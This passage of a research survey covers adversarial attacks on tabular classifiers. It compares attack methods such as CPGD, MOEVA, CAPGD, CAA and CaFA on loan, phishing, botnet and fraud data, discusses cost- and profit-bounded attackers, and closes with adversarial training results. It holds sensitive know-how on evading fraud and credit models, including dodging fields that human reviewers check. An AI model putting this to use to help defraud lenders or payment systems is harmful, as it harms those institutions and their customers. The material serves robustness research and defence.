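| PGD | 0% | 22.2% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PGD, then solver | 2.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CPGD | 61.7% | 22.0% | 9.9% | 0% | 17.6% | 0% |
| MOEVA | 100% | 99.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

PGD fooled the botnet detector every time, but only with records that could not exist. Once the solver had made those records valid, none of them fooled the detector. The model's errors alone would suggest that the detector had no resistance to PGD, although none of the attacks would have worked on real traffic.

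### Where gradients go wrong

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and many columns do not allow small changes. Suppose the lender offers only 36- and 60-month terms. The gradient may show that a slightly longer term would help the attacker, but a step to 38 months is invalid, and rounding it to the nearest option restores 36. The gradient at 36 months also gives little information about the model's output at 60.

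Unordered categories are worse. If a table codes "renting" as 1, "owning" as 2 and "living with parents" as 3, increasing the value has no meaning. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (Mathov, Levy and colleagues, 2020) calls the derivative for such a column arbitrary at best. Image attacks that use only queries have similar trouble with categories. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) applied one of them, HopSkipJump, to a table with a state column, and the attack produced values as high as 247,739 in that column. A version that respected the column types avoided this, and the paper reports that the extra step added little to the running time.

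Relations between columns cause a different problem. A gradient step changes the term and the instalment as if they were independent, but the pair is valid only if it lies exactly on the curve given by the formula, and a straight step from a valid point usually leaves that curve. With 360 relations, the penalties can also pull the same column in opposite directions, which is how Simonetto and colleagues explain CPGD's failure on the botnet data.

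### Evolving a valid record

MOEVA (multi-objective evolutionary adversarial attack) starts with many copies of the original record and changes them over a series of generations, without using gradients. In each generation, it combines values from pairs of records, randomly alters some columns, and keeps the most promising results, judged by how low they score on three measures: the probability the model gives the correct class, the distance from the original, and the total penalty for broken rules.

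MOEVA compares records on detection probability, distance and penalty separately, rather than adding the three numbers together. It ranks one record above another if the first is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. For example, a botnet record with a detection probability of 0.4, a distance of 0.3 and a penalty of 0 ranks above one with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. If the second record instead has 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, neither ranks above the other, so MOEVA can keep both. The record with the 0.1 penalty is invalid, but it may later lose that penalty and become a better attack than the valid one.

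Starting from copies of the original record also helps, because the original obeys all the rules and combining two records keeps many of their values together. Simonetto and colleagues found that this worked better than starting from random records.

MOEVA needs the model's output probabilities but not its parameters, so it also works on random forests, which have no useful gradient. Its success rate on random forests ranged from 5.4 percent on botnet traffic to 41.5 percent on loans. Its main drawback is the number of queries it needs. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, researchers still do not clearly understand what makes gradient-free attacks effective under realistic constraints.

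### CAPGD and CAA

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, suspected that CPGD failed partly because of its design, which shrinks the steps on a fixed schedule regardless of progress. Their replacement, constrained adaptive projected gradient descent (CAPGD), starts with a step of twice the budget ε. At set points, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the attacker's objective, or if the best value has stopped improving.

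CAPGD also has momentum, which means that each move continues part of the previous one:

$$z^{k+1} = P\left(x^k + \eta^k \nabla L'(x^k)\right)$$

$$x^{k+1} = R\left(P\left(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k-x^{k-1})\right)\right)$$

Here L′ is the loss minus the penalties, $\eta^k$ is the step size, and P returns the record to the permitted distance from the original. The repair operator R then recalculates every column that a rule defines in terms of other columns. If a step changes the loan's term from 36 to 60 months, R sets the instalment to $222.44 before the next step. CAPGD runs once from the original record and once from a random point within that distance, in case starting from the original leads only to invalid records.

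The team removed these parts one at a time. Without repair, the TabNet network's accuracy under attack on the loan data was 30.4 percent instead of 6.3 percent. Repair made no clear difference on the phishing or hospital data, probably because few of their rules define one column exactly in terms of others. The adaptive step made a difference in more cases. On the hospital data, for example, TabNet's accuracy under attack was 42.3 percent without it and 10.2 percent with it.

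The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then uses MOEVA on the records where CAPGD failed. The experiments covered five neural networks designed for tabular data. The attacker could make changes with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 0.5, and an invalid record counted as a failed attack. The table shows how accurate some of the models remained on the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses or botnet traffic.

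| Data and model | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% |
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| Hospital, TabNet | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Botnet, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Botnet, RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
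| Botnet, TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Botnet, STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

TabTransformer had looked robust under the rules for phishing addresses only because CPGD was a weak attack. Across all datasets and models, CPGD succeeded on 132 original records, and LowProFool, which avoids columns an expert is likely to check, succeeded on three. CAPGD succeeded on all of these and 6,597 more. CAA, which runs CAPGD before MOEVA, also saves time where CAPGD works. It took 17 seconds to attack TabTransformer on phishing addresses, compared with 75 seconds for MOEVA alone.

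### The botnet results

CAPGD failed against all five botnet detectors. The botnet data has 756 columns and 360 relations, compared with 63 columns and 14 relations in the phishing data, so many more penalties can conflict. Better step sizes do not remove that conflict, but MOEVA avoids it by trying whole records instead of following the sum of the gradients.

All five detectors used the same data and the same rules, yet CAA reduced one detector's accuracy to zero and left two unaffected, so the rules alone do not explain the contrast. Part of it came from the length of the search. After 100 generations of MOEVA, RLN had 94.0 percent accuracy and looked almost as robust as TabTransformer, but after 1,000 generations its accuracy was 0.0 percent. VIME's accuracy fell from 40.8 to 0.2 percent with the same increase.

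TabTransformer and STG stayed above 95 percent accuracy even in the longer search. With the original search length but ten times the $\ell_2$ budget, TabTransformer kept 86.5 percent and STG 95.3 percent. These two models may be harder to fool, or fooling them may take a search that nobody has tried. On the loan data, STG kept 38.5 percent accuracy with a budget of 1 but 48.9 percent with a budget of 5. Every record allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one, so at the larger budget the attack missed adversarial examples that it found at the smaller one. Accuracy under CAA is therefore an upper limit on a model's robustness.

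*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses CAPGD and CAA to attack large models pretrained for use on many different tables.

### A valid record can have a different correct answer

CAA combines the validity rules with a norm limit, which is still needed because a valid change can alter the correct answer. If a borrower really changes a loan's term from 36 to 60 months, the monthly payment falls by about $110, and someone who would have defaulted may now repay. In the 2023 version, Simonetto and colleagues assume that the correct answer stays the same within the limit, but they cannot check this for a loan that nobody made. The assumption is safer for phishing, because a page that steals passwords is still a phishing page after the attacker shortens its address.

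The limit is also meant to keep changes from attracting attention. The 2024 paper uses the $\ell_2$ norm because it is common in other research. This makes the results comparable, but it does not show that a bank employee would overlook a change of 0.5.

### Learning the rules from data

Writing rules by hand takes expertise, and whoever writes them may miss some. Mathov and colleagues instead rely on the distribution of genuine records. They call an altered record consistent if its probability, given its class, is above a threshold. A record with 2.5 children fails because no genuine record has that value. A record in which someone dies before being born fails even though the birth and death years are each possible on their own. They also forbid changes to immutable columns such as blood type.

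The attack trains a neural network f to map each row to a list of continuous numbers, which is its position in a latent space. Training places related categories and typical combinations of columns near each other, which makes distances and gradients more meaningful. A second network learns to classify these lists, and the two networks together imitate the target model. The attacker looks for a record that the imitation misclassifies and that stays close to the original in the latent space, then relies on the attack transferring to the target. The target can therefore be a model without gradients, such as a set of decision trees.

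This approach needs no list of rules, but it cannot guarantee that a record satisfies an exact rule. A 60-month loan with an instalment of $225 may lie close to genuine loans in the latent space and still violate the formula. Mathov and colleagues tested three datasets and concluded that models for mixed tables are as vulnerable as models for images. Their success criterion is harder to verify than CAA's, because a program can evaluate a formula exactly but can only estimate how probable a record is.

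*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) derives explicit rules from the data in the form of denial constraints, which list conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of records. For example, two loans cannot have the same amount and interest rate if one has a longer term but an instalment at least as high. Changing the original loan's term to 60 months and leaving the instalment at $332.14 breaks this rule, because the record conflicts with the genuine 36-month loan. The rule is true but still allows some invalid records, such as a 60-month loan with an instalment of $300, when the correct figure is $222.44.

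Once it has the rules, CaFA alters the record with TabPGD, a version of PGD for tables. TabPGD scales each step to the range of the column and rounds whole-number columns to whole numbers. For categories, it adds up the gradients over many steps and switches to the category with the largest total. An optional extension reduces the number of altered columns. Finally, a solver changes as few further columns as possible to satisfy the mined rules. This resembles the PGD-and-solver combination that failed in 2021, but the solver now has less to repair and is less likely to undo the attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) has since used CaFA to test an older family of models.

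### How good the mined rules are

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the mined rules for completeness and soundness. Completeness is the share of genuine records that satisfy all the mined rules. To measure soundness, they broke known rules in genuine records and counted how often the altered records violated the mined rules. The results below are for records of a bank's customers. Valiant's algorithm, which an earlier team had used for attacks, is an older method of learning logical rules.

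| Source of the rules | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, medium set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The large set catches every error but rejects most real customers. Ben-Tov and colleagues used the medium set, which still rejects about one in nine real customers and misses a quarter of the errors.

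The choice of rules strongly affects how vulnerable a model appears. On the bank data, CaFA's success rate was about 78 percent with a lenient set of rules and about 30 percent with a set close to the best balance. Some attacks that fail under the stricter set may involve records that could really exist. Two studies can therefore report different success rates for the same model because they use different rules for what counts as a valid customer.

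Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to carry out the attacks on 11 real phishing pages, using each altered row as a guide to edit the page's address and code by hand. Up to about 55 percent of the pages evaded the detector while looking the same to visitors. But the mined rules brought no improvement over altering few columns. The rules missed subtle relations between the shares of different kinds of link on a page, so the solver sometimes "repaired" a row into one that no page could have. The test was small, with only 11 pages and one detector, but it is one of the few that check whether a valid row leads to a working object.

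### Attackers who do not know the rules

CAA and CaFA assume a well-informed attacker. Real attackers may not know which columns the model uses, let alone the relations between them. Simonetto and colleagues therefore defined ten scenarios, with five levels of access to the model and its training data. At each level, one attacker knows the rules for a valid record and another does not.

Knowing the validity rules matters more when an attack changes many columns. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this on phishing data, using rules from Valiant's algorithm. Ordinary PGD produced valid adversarial examples for 3.3 percent of records without the rules and 67.1 percent with them. For CaFA, the figures were 77.7 and 87.6 percent. An attack that respects column types and changes little often keeps a record valid without knowing the rules, because the record was valid to begin with. However, Valiant's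 rules caught few errors on the bank data, so the 77.7 percent may overstate CaFA's success against a system with good checks.

The team that introduced Valiant's rules to this field reported that attacks obeying them succeeded at most 60 percent of the time, and argued that domain constraints make models more robust. CaFA succeeded 87.6 percent of the time on the same kind of test, which suggests that much of this apparent robustness was due to weak attacks, as it was with CPGD.

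An attacker who changes the real object may not need to know the rules that make a record valid. When a loan applicant ticks "60 months" on the form, the lender's software calculates the instalment, so the row is valid even if the applicant has never seen the formula. The applicant will find it harder to predict the model's output, since lenders often add columns that outsiders cannot see. Someone who submits finished rows directly, for example through a compromised partner company, has to calculate the instalment correctly.

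### Staying on the data manifold

Genuine records fill only a small part of the space of possible rows. Researchers call this part the data manifold, and some recent attacks stay on or near it instead of checking a list of rules. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) does this with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress a record into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. The attacker changes these numbers, which give the record's position in a latent space, and the second network turns them back into a full row. Mathov and colleagues instead use their latent space to measure distance and fool an imitation of the target model.

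Columns that move together in the training data should then move together in the attack. If longer loans usually have lower instalments, the rebuilt record will probably show both changes. This helps make the record plausible as well as valid, because the method avoids values that are each possible but rarely occur together, such as a high income and very low spending. But the networks only approximate the data, so they may return an instalment of $225 or slightly alter a column that the attacker cannot change. They may also rule out records of unusual but real people.

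Other learned attacks generate records from scratch. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe one that trains a generator on deliberately false class labels, so that it produces realistic records that belong to one class but resemble another. Because there is no original record, there is no distance from it to limit, and the new record's correct label is harder to determine.

*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) uses a diffusion model to move altered loan records closer to satisfying six explicit relations, and measures the remaining error as the sum of squared violations. The attack fooled the classifier about as often as CAPGD and other methods, with much smaller violations. Smaller violations help only if the system tolerates rounding, because a system that requires the exact instalment will reject an error of $1 as well as one of $100.

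*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) returns to gradients and gives each rule its own adjustable weight, known as a Lagrange multiplier. CPGD counts all penalties equally, so a few violations can persist while the total falls. Separate weights let the search weight the most important or strictest rules more heavily. The method can also learn rules from data and build a universal perturbation, a single change applied to every record. Such a change is difficult to keep valid, because adding 24 months to every loan requires recalculating each loan's instalment separately. The paper reports success rates between 2.9 and 47.9 percent higher than the strongest earlier method.

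## The attacker's cost as a replacement for imperceptibility

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) argue in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* that researchers should limit attacks on tabular data by their cost to the attacker rather than by how noticeable they are. They use the example of a fraudster who wants to make a $200 payment from an Android phone. A fraud detector that considers only the amount and the device flags the payment.

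They first point out that an imperceptible change is hard to define when a row mixes numbers and categories. A payment of $201 looks much like one of $200, but it is unclear how large an increase would be perceptible. The question hardly makes sense for the device, because an iPhone is neither close to nor far from an Android phone.

Even a clear definition of imperceptibility might not describe what limits a fraudster. If a $2,000 payment gets past the detector, the fraudster has no reason to stop at $201. Money and effort do limit the fraudster, since a different device or a new card costs money. The reward also matters. Most research on images treats all errors as equally valuable to the attacker, but a fraudulent payment of $2,000 may bring in ten times as much as one of $200.

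Kireev and colleagues point out that Lowd and Meek looked for the lowest-cost way to evade a classifier as early as 2005, and that researchers largely switched to norms after the discovery of adversarial images.

### A budget or a minimum profit

Kireev and colleagues define two kinds of attacker. A cost-bounded attacker has a fixed budget ε and looks for a valid record x′ that satisfies

$$F(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad c(x,x') \le \varepsilon$$

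Here x is the original record, y is its correct class, F is the model's output and c is the cost of turning x into x′. The cost replaces the norm in the standard problem. It can cover any type of column, and it can be higher for raising a value than for lowering it, which is impossible with a norm.

A utility-bounded attacker also considers the gain g from a successful attack and requires a profit of at least τ:

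$$g(x') - c(x,x') \ge \tau$$

Suppose an attack costs $30. It makes a profit of $170 on a $200 payment but loses $10 on a $20 payment. An attacker with a budget of $30 could carry out either attack, but one seeking a profit would attempt only the larger payment. If the attacker cannot change the gain g, the condition gives each record its own budget, g − τ. With τ at $50, the attacker would spend up to $150 on the $200 payment and nothing on the $20 one.

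### Buying the most effective change first

To find affordable attacks, Kireev and colleagues treat the valid records as points in a network and link any two that differ in a single column. The attacker starts at the original record and moves from one record to the next. At each step, the search picks the change with the highest value of

$$\frac{\text{increase in the model's score for the class the attacker wants}}{\text{cost of the change}}$$

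If one change raises the score by 0.20 for $10 and another raises it by 0.30 for $30, the search picks the first, because it raises the score by 0.02 per dollar instead of 0.01. The search needs only the model's scores, so it also works on decision trees.

A greedy search like this can overspend. Suppose the score starts at 0.25 and has to exceed 0.50, and each change adds a fixed amount regardless of order. The $30 change alone would be enough, but the search picks the $10 change first, which raises the score only to 0.45. It then has to add the $30 change, for a total of $40. With a budget of $30, it would miss the attack.

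In practice, this rarely happened. Kireev and colleagues compared the greedy search with a slower one that always finds the cheapest attack. Against TabNet, a neural network, the greedy attacks cost 3 percent more on average. Across all models, the median attack cost no more than necessary, but the average was 80 percent higher because a few attacks cost over 100 times the minimum.

### Attacks on accounts, payments and loans

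Kireev and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets and chose the prices themselves, partly from what sellers on darknet markets charged.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Examples of assumed prices | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot, about 3,400 accounts | Whether an account is a bot | $2 to change the number of tweets or replies | Number of followers |
| IEEECIS, about 600,000 payments | Whether a payment is fraudulent | $0.10 for the device type, $0.20 for the email domain, $20 for the card type | Amount of the payment |
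| HomeCredit, about 300,000 applicants | Whether the applicant will repay | $0.10 for the hour of the application, $100 for car ownership, $1,000 for the level of education | Amount of the loan |

On the payment data, the attack fooled the models 45 percent of the time with a $10 budget and 57 percent with a $30 budget, averaged over logistic regression, boosted decision trees and TabNet. At these prices, a $10 budget covers only a new device type and email domain, so the attacker needed just 30 cents to reach 45 percent. A $30 budget covers all three changes that the experiment allows, which together cost $20.30.

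On the bot accounts, the attack succeeded 80 percent of the time with a budget of $1,000, but only 22 percent of the time when it also had to make a profit. The second figure depends on the crude assumption that each follower is worth one dollar, because the profit is calculated by subtracting dollars from a number of followers.

Successful attacks on the payment models earned an average of about $10 to $125, depending on the model, and attackers could get nearly every payment past TabNet. Attacks on the loan models earned $400,000 to $600,000 on average. Those profits count the whole loan as gain, which fits a borrower who repays none of it. Kireev and colleagues also adapted projected gradient descent to the same prices, but it succeeded less often than the greedy search and cost more.

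### Training against a budget or a profit

Adversarial training needs many attacks, and Kireev and colleagues report that the greedy search takes 1 to 10 seconds for each one. They therefore train on a simplified problem that projected gradient descent can handle, in which a record can mix categories. If changing from Visa to MasterCard costs $20, changing to half Visa and half MasterCard costs $10. No such card exists, but the enlarged set of records still contains every real one the attacker can afford. If a category's alternatives have different prices, the training uses the lowest, so it may include attacks that are too expensive but does not leave out affordable ones.

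Cost-bounded training gives the simulated attacker the same budget for every record. Utility-bounded training sets the budget at g − τ, or at zero if that is negative, so a lower τ means stricter training.

A much simpler defence is to remove every column the attacker can change. Kireev and colleagues used it as a baseline:

| Model | TwitterBot | IEEECIS | HomeCredit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77.5% | 75.5% | 68.0% |
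| Changeable columns removed | 77.3% | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| Random guessing | 56.6% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

Removing the columns barely lowers accuracy on the bot accounts, so adversarial training has little benefit there. On the loan data, removing them eliminates most of the model's predictive power.

When the training matched the attacker, both kinds of training worked on the payment and loan data. Attackers with a fixed budget made substantial profits only if they spent more than the training had assumed. But on the payment data, cost-bounded training with a budget of $30 lowered accuracy so much that removing the three columns was the better choice. This is unsurprising because $30 pays for every possible change to those columns, and a model that withstands all of these changes can hardly use the columns.

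On the loan data, cost-bounded training gave little protection against attackers seeking a profit. With a $4,000 budget, it increased their profit in some tests. A single budget protects all records equally, although some are more valuable than others. An attacker would lose money by spending $4,000 to get a $3,000 loan, but one who expects to keep $500,000 could profitably spend far more. The training may also have made the model rely on columns that are expensive to change but still worth changing for a large loan.

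Utility-bounded training helped against both kinds of attacker. On the loan data, even training that ignored attacks with profits below one million reduced the attack success rate by 40 percent without affecting accuracy. Kireev and colleagues recommend utility-bounded training when the defender doesn't know the attacker's objective, although cost-bounded training did better against attackers with small fixed budgets.

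These experiments assume that the attacker cannot change the gain, which rules out the move from $200 to $2,000 in the opening example. In an additional test on payments, the attacker could raise the amount at a cost of $1 per extra dollar, so a larger payment brought no extra profit. Training still helped, but stricter training no longer reliably gave more protection. A fraudster who spends someone else's money would pay much less to raise the amount, so the test provides little evidence about such an attacker.

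### People who review transactions

People still check some records, so a fraudster who ignores appearances may get caught. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) describes fraud detection systems in which staff inspect risky payments by hand. Like LowProFool, the paper's attacks are designed to avoid the fields that people check most. They altered up to 64 percent fewer of the commonly checked fields than standard attacks did. They fooled the team's own model every time and a deployed production system 13.6 percent of the time.

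Whether a reviewer sees an attack also depends on which decisions the system sends for review. *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) studies an overdraft approval system built by the bank BGL BNP Paribas. The system automatically approves requests it classifies as safe and sends only the rejected ones to an employee, who can overrule the rejection. An attacker whose request is approved therefore avoids the employee. The bank later checks whether the customer has repaid, but by then the money may be gone.

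Ghamizi and colleagues started from 4,000 requests that the system had correctly rejected. Standard attacks fooled the model up to 80 percent of the time but never produced a valid record. Their own search, CoEvA2, a forerunner of MOEVA, combined four goals: a valid record, an approval, a small change and a large overdraft. They then removed some of these goals:

| Goals of the search | Valid | Approved | Both | Both, with an overdraft above 1,000 |
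|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |
| No goal for the amount | 100% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 0% |
| No goal for a small change | 0% | 31.2% | 0% | 0% |

The second row supports Kireev and colleagues' point about gain. The attack without a goal for the amount had a slightly higher success rate than the full one, but it never obtained an overdraft above 1,000 currency units, the least the team considered relevant. The last row shows a use for distance unrelated to hiding the attack. Without a limit on how far it strayed from a real request, the search never found a valid request. After the team retrained the system on successful attacks, the same search found no more of them, though a longer or different search might.

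Kireev and colleagues answer the objection about reviewers by including the risk of detection in the profit. If the attacker estimates the probability of detection as q and gains nothing when caught, the expected profit is

$$(1-q)\,g - c$$

If an attack gains $200 and costs $30, a 30 percent risk of detection leaves an expected profit of $110, while a 90 percent risk leads to an expected loss of $10. A conspicuous change is one with a high risk of detection. In a fully automatic system, this risk may be close to zero, so the change's appearance hardly matters.

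This answer works in principle, but it requires an estimate of what reviewers notice, and human studies have yet to provide one for tabular data. It also conflicts with the assumption of a constant gain, because different changes carry different risks. Suspicion often comes from a combination of values, which a sum of separate column costs doesn't capture.

### Prices that the defender does not know

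Defenders have to guess what attackers pay, although the attackers themselves probably know. Kireev and colleagues argue that a defender needs only a lower limit on each price. A model that withstands an attacker who pays $10 for a card also withstands one who pays $20.

However, if a cautious defender assumes that every change costs the attacker almost nothing, the model has to ignore the columns, as in the baseline that removes them. If the defender guesses too high a cost, training overlooks attacks that the attacker can afford. On the loan data, a defender who trained against a budget of 10 left high profits to an attacker with 1,000. Kireev and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it depends on the attacker's costs, budget and gains.

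Prices can also be hard to express as a distance. Some applicants improve their credit score by "piggybacking", which means paying someone with good credit to share an account. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such deal costs $10,000 and moves the score halfway to the maximum of 1. Raising a score from x to x′ then costs

$$10{,}000 \times \log_2\frac{1-x}{1-x'}$$

Raising the score from 0.50 to 0.75 costs $10,000, and so does raising it from 0.90 to 0.95, although the first rise is five times as large. They acknowledge not knowing how the agencies calculate the score, so the formula is only an illustration. CaFA, which *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* describes as cost-aware, instead aims for few, small changes. Their number and size are easier to calculate but less informative about what an attacker pays.

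The prices are also for a single attack. A fraudster who buys a phone number for $10 may be able to use it for many applications, so the cost per attack could fall well below the defender's lower limit.

A defender could also prepare for several possible attackers. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) does this for image classifiers by training against a chosen set of incentives. Ordinary adversarial training guards against every wrong label, and it lowered one model's accuracy on unaltered photographs from 93.1 to 79.8 percent. A real attacker may want only a few wrong labels, for example to make a stop sign pass for a "yield" sign. Training against a smaller set of incentives can preserve more accuracy, but the set may leave out the real attacker's. A fraud detector has only two labels, so its defender would have to vary the attacker's prices and gains instead.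 *FraudBench* (2026) likewise lists unequal attacker capabilities among the things a fraud detection test should cover.

### Columns that change together

Kireev and colleagues priced each column separately and say that they avoided columns that depend on one another, but some of their loan columns appear to be dependent. Three columns record, for each pair of the applicant's registered address, home and workplace, whether the two are in different regions. If all three places are in the same region, an attacker can pay $100 to change just one of these columns. But if the home is in the same region as both the registered address and the workplace, those two cannot be in different regions. Some of the reported attacks on loans may therefore use impossible records.

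Assigning a separate cost to each column can also overstate the total cost of an attack. For example, an applicant who gives a false home address may change several columns but incur only one cost. In card payments, the attacker changes raw details of a transaction, and the bank uses these to calculate further columns that the attacker cannot edit directly. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* accounts for this by applying each change in the raw details to the calculated columns during training.

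This objection applies to the experiments more than to the idea. The definitions require a valid record, so they can include rules like those in CAA, and they can assign a cost to a real action instead of to a change in one column. The greedy search would then need steps that change several columns together.

### Evasion and genuine change

Kireev and colleagues deliberately drop the requirement that the correct class stay the same. They argue that an attack is a threat whenever the attacker reaches the goal with a valid record and within budget. For payments this makes little difference, because a stolen card is still stolen after the thief switches phones. But they also let the attacker change a loan applicant's income, at $1 for each extra dollar. If the applicant really earns more, approval may be the right decision, but Kireev and colleagues would still count it as an error, because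 their success rate compares the model's output with the original class.

Research on strategic classification studies people who change their data in response to a decision rule. According to *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), Hardt and colleagues formalised the problem in 2016 as a game in which the decision-maker chooses a rule first and people then respond to it. Each person picks the change a that maximises

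$$f(x+a) - c(a;x)$$

where f is the classifier's decision and c is the cost of the change. This is the same trade-off between gain and cost that Kireev and colleagues use, but these people are not necessarily attackers.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use cause and effect to separate gaming from improvement. Gaming changes the prediction but not the outcome that the model is trying to predict, while improvement changes both. For a person with the data x, they measure improvement as

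$$I(f;x) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y \text{ after the change}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid X=x\right]$$

where Y is the true outcome. Suppose an applicant has a 60 percent chance of repaying. If she puts a friend's car in her name for a week, the chance stays at 60 percent, so the improvement is 0 and she is gaming the model. If she finds a better-paid job and the chance rises to 75 percent, the improvement is 0.15.

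The data alone may not show whether a person has improved or has only changed the prediction. Miller and colleagues give the example of a company that prefers programmers who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, an applicant who contributes more is improving. If good programmers merely tend to contribute more, the same effort changes the prediction but not the applicant's skill. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a classifier that encourages improvement requires solving a causal inference problem, so knowing the cost of changing each feature is not enough.

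How people respond still depends on how hard each option is. An exam score does not cause knowledge, but if studying is easier than cheating, a rule based on the score will lead people to learn. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a classifier encourages improvement this way even though it uses only a column that has no effect on the outcome.

Classical strategic classification assumes that the changes people make never affect the true outcome. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) explains that this holds only if none of the columns people can change causes the outcome. The assumption is reasonable for the bot accounts and payments, since buying retweets does not make a bot human. In the loan data, it fits the hour of the application but probably not income or employment. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*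 drops the assumption and allows both manipulation and improvement in one model, without specifying beforehand which columns are causal.

Defending a loan model by training it to resist changes in income makes it give income less weight, whether an applicant invented the figure or earned it. This protects the lender from false claims, but it also makes it harder for someone whose finances have improved to get a loan.

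## Defences for tabular classifiers

Adversarial training needs new adversarial examples throughout training, and valid ones for tabular data are slow to generate. The greedy search by Kireev and colleagues takes 1 to 10 seconds per attack. At five seconds each, attacking each of the roughly 915,000 loans in the LCLD training set once, in sequence, would take 53 days. Simonetto and colleagues (2023) cite work by Dyrmishi and colleagues, which found that attacks on real objects, such as programs, also take a great deal of computation.

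### Training on records that could not exist

Defenders can save time by training on records that break the rules. Kireev and colleagues did this when they let a card be half Visa and half MasterCard, and their models still became harder to fool with real cards. If B is the set of changes within the attacker's limit and V is the set of changes that leave a record valid, then

$$\max_{\delta\in B\cap V} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in B} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

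Valid changes are a subset of the changes within the limit, so the worst valid change cannot be worse than the worst change within the limit. For example, a model that rejects a risky loan for every combination of term and instalment within the limit also rejects it for the combinations that obey the instalment formula.

Training only approximates the maximum on the right. A gradient attack may keep finding errors on impossible records and miss errors on valid records that a slower search would find. The model may also become less accurate because it is trained to resist changes that no attacker could make.

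Testing is different, because an attack that ignores the rules usually ends at an invalid record, and its failure is little evidence of how the model handles valid records nearby. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) measured how much this matters by testing models with CAA, which searches for valid records, and with attacks that ignore the relations between columns. It counted any invalid record as a failed attack. The table shows the accuracy of models without adversarial training on the class an attacker would want to disguise.

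| Data and model | No attack | Attack that ignores the rules | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 7.9% |
| Loans, STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 53.6% |
| Phishing, RLN | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| Phishing, STG | 93.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |

A bank that relied on the attack that ignores the rules would choose TabTransformer over STG for its loans, although STG is far more robust to valid attacks. Counting errors on impossible records as successes would instead overstate the attack's success, as it would have for projected gradient descent on the botnet data in 2021. Examples that break the rules are therefore a poor way to test a model, though they can be useful for training it.

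### Gains and collapses in TabularBench

TabularBench is a public benchmark of more than 200 models, covering five neural network architectures and five datasets: loans, phishing addresses, botnet traffic, hospital patients and malware. Simonetto and colleagues trained each architecture with and without adversarial examples, and with and without synthetic data. The table shows accuracy under CAA before and after adversarial training, for models trained without synthetic data.

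| Model | Loans | Phishing | Hospital | Botnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 7.9 → 70.3% | 8.9 → 56.7% | 45.9 → 65.1% | 95.3 → 95.3% |
| RLN | 0.0 → 63.0% | 10.8 → 56.2% | 60.9 → 66.6% | 94.0 → 97.1% |
| VIME | 2.4 → 10.4% | 49.5 → 69.8% | 50.3 → 52.1% | 40.8 → 94.0% |
| STG | 53.6 → 12.1% | 58.0 → 90.0% | 63.8 → 45.2% | 95.3 → 95.1% |
| TabNet | 0.4 → 0.0% | 11.0 → 91.8% | 5.3 → 58.4% | 0.0 → 0.2% |

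The paper's summary gives 50.3 percent for STG on the hospital data before adversarial training, but its detailed results give 63.8 percent, which is close to what a later study found. All the malware models kept at least 92 percent even without adversarial training. The malware dataset has 24,222 columns, so the search may have been too short to find successful attacks, as it was for some botnet detectors.

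Simonetto and colleagues write that adversarial training improved robustness in every case, but their results contradict this. STG's robustness fell by more than 40 percentage points on the loan data. After adversarial training, TabNet recognised only 0.2 percent of botnet traffic, even without an attack. Its overall accuracy on the botnet data was still 99.3 percent, because more than 99 percent of the traffic is legitimate. On the loan data, TabNet predicted that every borrower would repay, which is correct about 80 percent of the time.

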